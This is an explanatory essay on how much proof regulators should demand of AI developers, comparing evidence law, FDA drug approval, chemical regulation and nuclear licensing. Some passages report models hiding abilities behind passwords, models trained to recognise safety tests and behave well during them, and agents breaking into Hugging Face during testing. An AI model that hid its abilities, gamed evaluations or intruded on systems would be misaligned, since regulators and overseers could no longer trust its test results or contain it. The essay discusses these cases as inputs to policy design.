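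A strict judge can also undervalue existing research by examining each study alone. Suppose four independent studies each double the odds that a chemical causes cancer. Starting from even odds, any one of them raises the probability to only 67%, but together they raise it to 94%. If the judge excludes each study because it can't support the conclusion by itself, the jury hears none of them. Justice John Paul Stevens raised a similar concern in *Joiner*, where the experts had said they based their opinion on all the studies together.

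Defenders of gatekeeping reply that a court can't make up for missing research by guessing. The appeals judge Richard Posner wrote in a 1996 case about a nicotine patch that "law lags science; it does not lead it". Guesses can also do harm. Bendectin's manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of the lawsuits, and American women had no approved drug with the same ingredients until 2013.

Both sides have a point, but the problem comes mainly from the burden of proof. Excluding weak evidence hurts whichever side needs it to prove its case, so strict gatekeeping would favour an untested AI model only if the regulator had to prove danger.

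### Conclusions from a machine

Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who use AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee on evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold such evidence to the same requirements as an expert's testimony.

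The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The wording in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "basic scientific instruments". Most commenters thought this wording was too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

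In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence. Under the new version, a party would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional cases. The committee then decided to consult experts before going further. They met in October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

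Rule 707 now looks unlikely to take effect soon, if at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

The committee's draft note would be useful to an AI regulator even if the rule never takes effect. It tells judges to consider:

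- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the system hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the result could still show reliability by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by presenting validation studies with a low error rate. AI developers often have one language model grade another's answers, and a regulator could apply the same standard to the grader.

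The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes that divides the burdens sensibly. A party who claims that a recording is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. A regulator could use a similar rule when someone accuses a developer of altering its test logs. Courts may not need the rule yet, since Baker Botts notes that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge.

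### A hacking test under Daubert

Suppose a developer asks its new model to break into 40 practice networks. The model fails every time, and the developer concludes that it can't carry out serious cyberattacks. A judge could ask the five *Daubert* questions about this evaluation.

The developer's conclusion is easy to test because one successful attack would refute it. A critic who says only that tests can miss things makes no claim that can be tested this way. Testability therefore favours the developer here, although a testable conclusion can still be false.

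**Error rate.** With no successes in 40 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 7%. This bound accounts only for chance on networks of this kind. The judge also needs to know how often such an evaluation misses an ability that a model has. Testers can estimate this by running the evaluation on models whose abilities they already know. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues did something similar in 2024, training "password-locked" models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often brought out the ability without the password.

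If an evaluation found the hidden ability in 17 of 20 locked models, its estimated miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% upper bound of about 34%. Even 34% might be too low, because an ability that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to find than one a model conceals by itself.

An evaluation's result depends heavily on how testers run it. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network on 5% of attempts. It will usually fail if testers allow one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if they allow 50 independent attempts. Unless a standard fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, two honest laboratories could report opposite results for the same model.

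A journal's peer review of an evaluation may take longer than the developer takes to replace the model. Publishing every detail could also help attackers. Outside specialists could review the work privately instead, but they would need the complete logs and access to the model.

Whether a test is generally accepted depends on which field the judge consults, as it did in *Frye*. Professional AI evaluators may accept a test done at the point of release, but safety engineers are more doubtful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. It also argues that no other safety-critical industry would accept a test at the point of release as enough.

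A careful judge would probably accept the evaluation as evidence of how the model did on these 40 networks, but reject the conclusion that the model can't carry out serious attacks. The gap between the results and that conclusion is the same kind as in *Joiner*. If the networks were realistic and the model had broken into ten of them, the judge could much more easily conclude that it has a dangerous ability.

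### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a separate institution, soon called the science court, to judge the scientific questions behind political decisions. He worried that scientists who advised the government often also argued for a particular policy. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones, keep advocates from acting as judges, and publish the judges' findings.

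A presidential task force under Kantrowitz published a detailed procedure in 1976:

1. An official chooses a policy dispute and appoints an advocate for each side.
2. Each advocate lists the factual claims that matter to the dispute, stated as the results of experiments or observations.
3. The other advocate accepts or challenges each claim, and a mediator helps them narrow their differences.
4. They argue the remaining claims before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, and cross-examine each other.
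5. The panel publishes its findings of fact and makes no recommendation about policy.

Minnesota came close to holding a science court in the 1970s. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across the state's farmland to carry power from a coal plant in North Dakota. Farmers feared for their health and resented losing land to supply power to other people. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed the court in 1977, but it never met because the two sides couldn't agree on its terms. The farmers wanted it to consider more than health and safety, including whether anyone needed the line, and they wanted construction to stop in the meantime. The cooperatives finished the line, and protesters toppled more than a dozen of its towers.

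Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, two Minnesota academics who followed the dispute, thought a science court would have turned a political conflict into a technical one. Whoever chose the court's questions would have decided in advance which of the farmers' objections counted.

Another difficulty, which the philosopher Richard Rudner identified in 1953, is that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Two scientists may therefore agree that there is a 3% chance that an AI model could help someone attack a power grid, but disagree about whether to call the model "dangerous".

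A panel can avoid this by publishing the 3% and leaving the threshold to officials. Values still affect which questions the panel hears and which evidence it collects, but this seems a reason to let both sides shape the list of questions rather than abandon the procedure. The second and third steps may be the most useful for AI. For example, the two sides could together test the factual claim "this model breaks into fewer than one in ten networks of this type within a day", whereas "this model is safe" would not qualify as a factual claim.

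Courts have also tried a less adversarial approach. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four neutral scientists to review the evidence. Lawyers for both sides could question them. Two years later, the scientists reported finding no convincing evidence that the implants caused diseases of the immune system. Such a panel works best when a large body of research already exists, as it did for implants by then. Often no such research exists for a new AI model.

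### The case that a system is dangerous

A safety case gives the reviewer only the developer's argument that its system is safe. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes that regulators also review a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. The reviewer would then be more like a judge who hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks, has cited this recommendation.

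Feakins and colleagues object that authorities in safety engineering, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They discuss the objection briefly and don't explain why the authorities rejected risk cases.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Ministry of Defence's decision was about a different idea from the one Clymer and colleagues proposed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", so that their writers would concentrate on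 what could go wrong. This reform of the safety case didn't involve a second team arguing the opposite side.

Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, would rather have developers publish risk reports than safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. This is good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that it doesn't always happen.

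How much a reviewer can learn from a risk case depends on who writes it and what access they have. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe. A well-funded team with full access finds a convincing way to cause harm in 80% of unsafe models, and mistakenly thinks it has found one in 20% of safe ones. If this team finds nothing, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to about 2.7%. A team with two days and no access to the logs might report a problem in 10% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. If that team finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9.5%, but the developer can still say that critics examined the model and found no problem.

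Risk cases also create a security problem, because a convincing account of how to build a weapon with a model's help also gives some of the instructions for building it. The reviewer would have to hear that evidence in private.

Experiments on debate give some support to the idea that non-experts judge better when they hear both sides. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to answer difficult questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. When a single expert who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, the judges were right 74% of the time. That rose to 84% when two experts argued for opposite answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between language models, and human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

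The debaters in these experiments could prove a point by quoting the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. There is no such text to settle a dispute about what an AI model will do after release. The nearest equivalent is the record of what the model did during testing, so critics would need the complete logs as well as the developer's summary.

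## When must a maker prove safety before selling?

In most markets, a company can sell a new product without permission, and anyone who wants to stop the sale has to show that the product is dangerous. An approval regime instead makes the company show that the product is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, defines such a regime as one in which a firm can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. If the evidence is too thin, the product stays off the market even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

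### Drugs

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. According to *Certified Safe*, the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. No law required a safety test. The main charge against the company was that it had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

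Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The FDA normally had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. This meant that a slow review could let an unsafe drug onto the market. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. If she had just been slow to read the file, thalidomide would have gone on sale by default. While the application was still pending, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

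Since 1962, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute, quoted in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. This standard doesn't require much certainty. A Senate committee explained in 1962 that good trials could be enough even if most of the evidence suggested the drug didn't work. But the standard is strict about the kind of evidence, and no number of testimonials from doctors can replace a controlled trial.

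Every drug has side effects, so the FDA judges safety by asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks when patients use it as the label directs. The agency may want greater certainty about the benefits of a riskier drug.

### What a second trial adds

The FDA long read "investigations" as meaning at least two trials. A trial usually counts as a success only if a useless drug would do that well by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. The chance that a useless drug passes two independent trials is

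0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625,

or about 6 in 10,000, compared with 250 in 10,000 for one trial.

As with the AI models that passed a safety test, the chance that an approved drug is useless also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose each trial detects 90% of the drugs that do:

| | 10% of tested drugs work | 50% of tested drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved drugs that are useless, one trial | 20% | 2.7% |
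| Share of approved drugs that are useless, two trials | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| Share of working drugs rejected, one trial | 10% | 10% |
| Share of working drugs rejected, two trials | 19% | 19% |

The second trial is very valuable if most candidate drugs are useless. If half of them work, it prevents few approvals of useless drugs and still rejects an extra 9% of the good ones.

According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, Marty Makary, who led the FDA until 2026, argued that one trial can have the same statistical power as two. He is right about errors due to chance. A single trial with a threshold of 0.0625% would match the two trials' false-positive rate and 81% detection rate with about a fifth fewer patients in total. But a second trial can also expose a fault in the first, such as patients guessing which treatment they had received. A larger trial with the same fault would reduce random error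 but not the error caused by the fault.

### The FDA moves towards one trial

Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on a related disease or on similar drugs. Approvals based on a single trial had become common well before the recent changes. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites an estimate that 66% of new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024 relied on a single trial.

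In February 2026, Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. They argued that companies now understand how their drugs act on the body, so fewer candidates are guesses. In the table's terms, they think drug development has moved towards the right-hand column. Legal experts told STAT (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*) that it wasn't clear whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether.

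Both men have since left. In June 2026 the FDA published a draft guidance that treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a normal route to approval, though Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) notes that the draft doesn't explicitly make this the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests the draft may even require the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. If so, the company would still have to persuade the FDA that its drug works, but the FDA would have to explain why it needed more evidence. The draft isn't binding, and comments closed on 22 September.

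The draft also says that the right threshold depends on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug would work. If that chance was low, a 2.5% threshold may let too many useless drugs through, while strong supporting evidence could justify a looser threshold. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that a separate draft from January allows some trials to depart from the usual false-positive limit if the company and the FDA agree in advance.

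### Pesticides and chemicals

An American company must also register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and show that it won't cause unreasonable harm. Under the EPA's rules, anyone who later wants the registration cancelled must first present a case that the pesticide is too dangerous. The company must then persuade the agency that the pesticide still deserves registration, and loses if doubt remains. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the company's burden in a dispute over heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides suspected of causing cancer.

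This departs from the default in *Greenwich Collieries*, which would put the burden of persuasion on whoever wants the registration cancelled. The exception exists because a registration reflects only what people knew when the EPA granted it. If the burden moved to the EPA on the day of approval, a company would gain by getting approved early and then not looking for problems. An AI law could copy the pesticide rule. A researcher who found a serious new way around a model's safeguards would have to present credible evidence, and the developer would then have to prove again that the model was safe enough to keep on the market.

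The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did not require companies to prove that industrial chemicals were safe before selling them. About 62,000 existing chemicals stayed on the market without review. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to a great deal of it. For many chemicals, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but didn't have to test its safety first.

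Banning an existing chemical was harder still. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the court held that the agency hadn't properly examined milder options or the dangers of substitutes. The court also thought some of the bans cost too much for the few lives they would save, and noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

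The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under this power for about 25 years. It had shown that asbestos was dangerous, but it also had to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough. If a law let a regulator stop an AI model only when no less restrictive measure would work, it would create the same problem, because the developer could always propose another filter or monitoring system for the regulator to rule out.

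In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" rule, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required the agency to decide on each new chemical before anyone could make it. In 2024 the EPA finally banned the last type of asbestos still in use. It must still find an unreasonable risk before restricting an existing chemical. In September 2025 it proposed judging each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, so it could find one use dangerous and another acceptable.

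The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more data. The company doesn't need approval to sell an ordinary registered chemical, and EU authorities must show an unacceptable risk to restrict it. The company must justify continued use only for listed substances of very high concern. A German government review in 2018 found that about a third of the registration files it checked for the highest-volume chemicals didn't meet the requirements. The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH in late 2025 but postponed it.

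Between them, these laws use every combination of the two burdens:

| | Who must bring evidence first | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, US since 1962 | Maker | Maker |
| Registered pesticide under challenge, US | Challenger | Maker |
| Existing chemical, US under the 1976 law | Regulator | Regulator |
| Ordinary registered chemical, EU | Maker | Regulator |

The European combination may suit AI models whose risks seem modest. It requires developers to run tests and hand over the results, but unclear results alone don't keep a model off the market.

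### What does delay cost?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug amendments had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs introduced in the United States had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16, and he found little sign that the drugs that were never introduced would have been worse than the rest. He estimated that the loss to patients equaled a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many more new drugs had reached Britain first than had reached the United States first, and called this the "drug lag".

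Defenders of the amendments replied that new drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962 and were falling in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to account for this by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the amendments caused only part of the American fall.

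The lag later disappeared even though companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. From 1992 they paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 64% of recent drugs approved in both places reached the American market before the European one. Much of the earlier delay therefore seems to have come from slow reviews. An AI regulator with too few specialists could cause similar delays under any standard of proof.

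Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug, while the people who die waiting for a good one (the "invisible graveyard") go unnoticed.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how cautious the FDA should be for each disease. They used the costs of error, as in the earlier threshold formula. Leaving out what happens during the trial itself, the expected cost per patient is

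½ × α × c₁ + ½ × β × c₂,

where α is the chance of approving a useless drug, β is the chance of rejecting one that works, c₁ is the harm from side effects and c₂ is the severity of the disease. Each ½ assumes that the drug is equally likely to work or not. For a trial of a given size, reducing α increases β, so a more severe disease justifies a higher α. The table gives results from Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same name, which set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug:

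| Disease | Severity (0 to 1) | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

On these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

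The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. Under the 27.86% limit, 22% of approved drugs would be useless if half of the candidates worked, but 72% would be useless if only one in ten did. Companies might also test worse drugs once they knew that more than a quarter of the useless ones would pass. Kaplow says the cost formula ignores this kind of change in behaviour.

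A more basic reason not to apply the pancreatic cancer figure to AI is that a developer's customers can't accept risk on behalf of other people. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk and gets any benefit. But if a criminal uses an AI model to build a weapon, the victims may never have used the model.

### An FDA for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, for several reasons:

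- It is hard to say what the product is. A pill has a fixed formula, but a developer can update a model, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools.
- Many of the possible harms are so poorly understood that nobody can give them meaningful probabilities.
- Harm can spread from one person or system to others.
- Different companies may train a model, adapt it and sell it, so it isn't obvious which one should need approval.

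They didn't rule approval out. They suggested that governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation while testing methods improved.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, partly because few companies can afford to train frontier models and they all do it in similar ways. It draws mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. Approval would come with conditions on deployment. This addresses some of Carpenter and Ezell's worries about defining the product, but *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them among the main unsolved problems.

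In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a less demanding version. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes a US standards body under federal oversight, possibly modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had been "shown to be effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts to get around safeguards. Business Standard adds that the body would update them every quarter. It also reports that the rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but would exempt less advanced models from startups and universities.

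The second stage would give developers the burden of proof, but the reported proposal leaves two gaps. First, it doesn't specify who must show that the tests are effective, or how convincingly. Developers could keep the scheme voluntary for years by disputing the tests, unless the law set a date or gave someone else the final decision. Second, it is unclear what happens if the body hasn't finished its review after 30 days. If the developer may then release the model, the scheme repeats the flaw that nearly let thalidomide through. The 30-day limit is also much shorter than an FDA drug review, which takes six to ten months and follows years of trials.

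Marcus, who had asked the US Senate in 2023 for something like FDA review, welcomed the proposal in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. A reader replied that developers would train their models to recognise a published test and behave well during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would make this harder, but would also make it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair result.

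### Replacing the label, the endpoint and the trial

Drug approval depends on three things that a general-purpose AI model lacks. The first is a defined use. The FDA judges a drug for the disease, dose and patients on its label, although doctors may legally prescribe it for other purposes. A chatbot has no comparable list of uses. A regulator could instead approve a way of deploying the model, for example as a coding assistant that can't reach the internet and runs only on the developer's servers. The developer would need a new approval before removing either limit. This approach can't work for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can ignore the conditions.

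The second is a measurable endpoint, the outcome a trial counts, such as survival. Nobody can wait to count the deaths from a catastrophe, so AI tests measure something else, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Drug regulators call a substitute measure like this a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA requires scientific evidence that it predicts what happens to patients. A treatment can improve a plausible surrogate and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In a controlled trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

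AI testers can't run that kind of check for catastrophes, but they can test whether surrogates predict smaller harms. If refusal rates don't predict how often criminals use a model for ordinary fraud, there is little reason to trust them to predict its use for weapons. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and normally has to confirm the benefit later. An AI regulator could similarly approve a limited release and require the developer to report misuse before expanding it. That would be reasonable only for harms that can be noticed and stopped while they are still small.

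The third is a controlled trial, which compares people who get the drug with similar people who don't. The forty-volunteer biology trial was one, but it is much harder to design a control group for an AI agent that might copy itself onto other computers, or for attackers who change their methods after each failure.

The FDA faces a similar problem with diseases so rare that a company can't find enough patients for a standard trial. Mondaq's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a draft policy under which the evidence for treatments such as gene editing would rest partly on identifying the exact defect that causes the disease and showing that the treatment corrects it. The closest equivalent for AI would be to find what inside a model produces a dangerous behaviour and show that training has removed it. Researchers can do this for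 some simple behaviours, but they can't yet inspect a frontier model and rule out every way it might cause a disaster.

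## What does "reasonable assurance" mean in nuclear licensing?

"Reasonable assurance" is the standard American regulators use for how sure they must be that a nuclear power plant won't melt down, since they can't test a plant by letting it do so. They have used the standard since the 1950s and have declined to turn it into a number.

### Two phrases for one finding

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build reactors. Before a plant could operate, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to find that it would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress didn't define adequate protection. The AEC's regulations required "reasonable assurance" that operating the plant wouldn't endanger the public, and courts have treated the two phrases as interchangeable. Strictly, adequate protection is how safe the plant must be, and reasonable assurance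 is how sure the regulator must be that the plant meets that standard.

The AEC also had the job of promoting nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes an AEC commissioner who feared in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it got started. The AEC had little operating experience to rely on, so it judged each application separately. Rogers McCullough, chair of its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". In 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

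"Reasonable assurance" has never meant certainty. In a case about emergency cooling systems, the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, quoted the regulator's statement that "we cannot — and do not — claim 'assurance' as an absolute".

### How much can wait until the plant is built?

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Advisory Committee's report on the reactor's safety was noncommittal at best, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued a construction permit without a public hearing. Three labor unions objected. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the AEC had to be as sure of a plant's safety before construction as before operation.

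The AEC had conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant radioactivity. It found reasonable assurance only that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate safely at the site, and it expected research to settle the remaining questions during construction. It said it would require a higher degree of reasonable assurance before allowing the plant to run.

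The Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote that reactor technology was changing so quickly that engineers might solve existing problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC couldn't count the money already spent as a reason to grant an operating licence. Even with a licence, the reactor would reach full power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

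Justice Douglas thought this was unrealistic. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant".

Later events gave Douglas some support. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted when a loose piece of metal, added late in the design as a safety feature, blocked the coolant. In 1984 a licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois operate because it doubted the quality of the work, but approved it later that year after more hearings. The reversal could be due to momentum, or the company may have answered the board's doubts.

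A law could similarly require less assurance before a developer trains an AI model than before it releases one. The developer would have spent heavily by the second decision, so Douglas's worry would apply. The first stage is riskier for AI, though, because a half-built reactor has no fuel and can't melt down, while a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing. A lower standard for training makes sense only if the developer can keep the model contained until release.

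### A fault under the foundations

Geologists found a fault in the rock while a Virginia utility was digging the foundations of its North Anna plant. The NRC's rules treated a fault as dangerous if, among other things, it had moved in the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly in the past 500,000. After a twelve-day hearing, the agency's licensing board found reasonable assurance that this fault was not dangerous. A citizens' group argued that reasonable assurance should mean proof beyond reasonable doubt.

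Judge Van Pelt (1976), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected the reading that "reasonable assurance" means proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The regulations allowed operation "without undue risk", which implies that some risk is acceptable, and he thought the criminal standard too demanding for a science as imprecise as the study of earthquakes. He added that the utility had met even that standard, since clay-like weathered rock above the fault had lain undisturbed for at least 500,000 years and two other dating methods also indicated that the fault was very old.

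The licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence". The agency's appeal board declined to choose a standard because the evidence was strong enough under any of them, and the court agreed. Later NRC practice separates three questions:

- Who must persuade the agency? The applicant.
- How certain must the agency be of a disputed fact, such as the age of a fault? A preponderance of the evidence is enough.
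- What must those facts add up to? Reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

Opponents of a licence renewal for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey wanted 95% confidence that a corroded steel shell around the reactor was still thick enough. In its 2009 decision, CLI-09-7, the NRC answered that reasonable assurance doesn't equal 95% or any other percentage, and depends on technical judgment and compliance with the regulations.

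This is less lax than it sounds, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a rule requires a steel wall to be at least 20 mm thick. Measurements average 21 mm, with a standard error of 1 mm. If the engineers know nothing else about the wall, there is about an 84% chance that it meets the rule. That satisfies the preponderance standard, but a 95% chance would require an average of about 21.6 mm.

The wall has an 84% chance of meeting the rule, but its chance of being safe may be much higher, because the rule may include a large margin. An 84% chance of safety would be far too low for a nuclear plant. If the wall would hold at any thickness above 15 mm, the measured average is six standard errors above the point of failure. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the wall is too thin to hold is about one in a billion. Nearly all of that certainty comes from the conservative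 rule rather than the standard of proof.

In 2011 an earthquake on a different fault, about 11 miles from North Anna, shook the plant harder than its designers had assumed, so the plant needed its safety margins. The reactors shut down safely, with no serious damage.

### Can the regulator consider cost?

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, and may weigh costs against benefits only for improvements beyond that level. Under the NRC's current rule, such an improvement must substantially increase safety and be worth its cost.

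This differs from the cost formula, which uses the harm from a false alarm to set the threshold. Under the Act, a plant whose owner can't afford adequate protection doesn't operate, however useful its electricity would be. In practice, cost can still influence the decision, because the NRC has never defined adequate protection in general terms, and an official who thinks a safeguard costs too much can call it an extra instead of a necessity.

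### When compliance counts as safety

If a utility complies with the NRC's regulations, the agency and the courts presume reasonable assurance, so the utility doesn't have to prove from first principles that its plant is safe. ELR's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975) summarises a case about the Maine Yankee plant, in which the court held that the NRC didn't have to make a separate safety finding beyond its regulations and its environmental review.

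*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a critical law journal note from 1980, concludes that this presumption had become irrebuttable in practice. It explains that opponents had to show something about the particular plant that cast doubt on the regulations. If a problem affected every plant of the same type, the NRC could move it to a general proceeding and keep licensing plants in the meantime. By 1979 the agency had listed more than a hundred such problems and classed only 17 of them as "unresolved safety issues".

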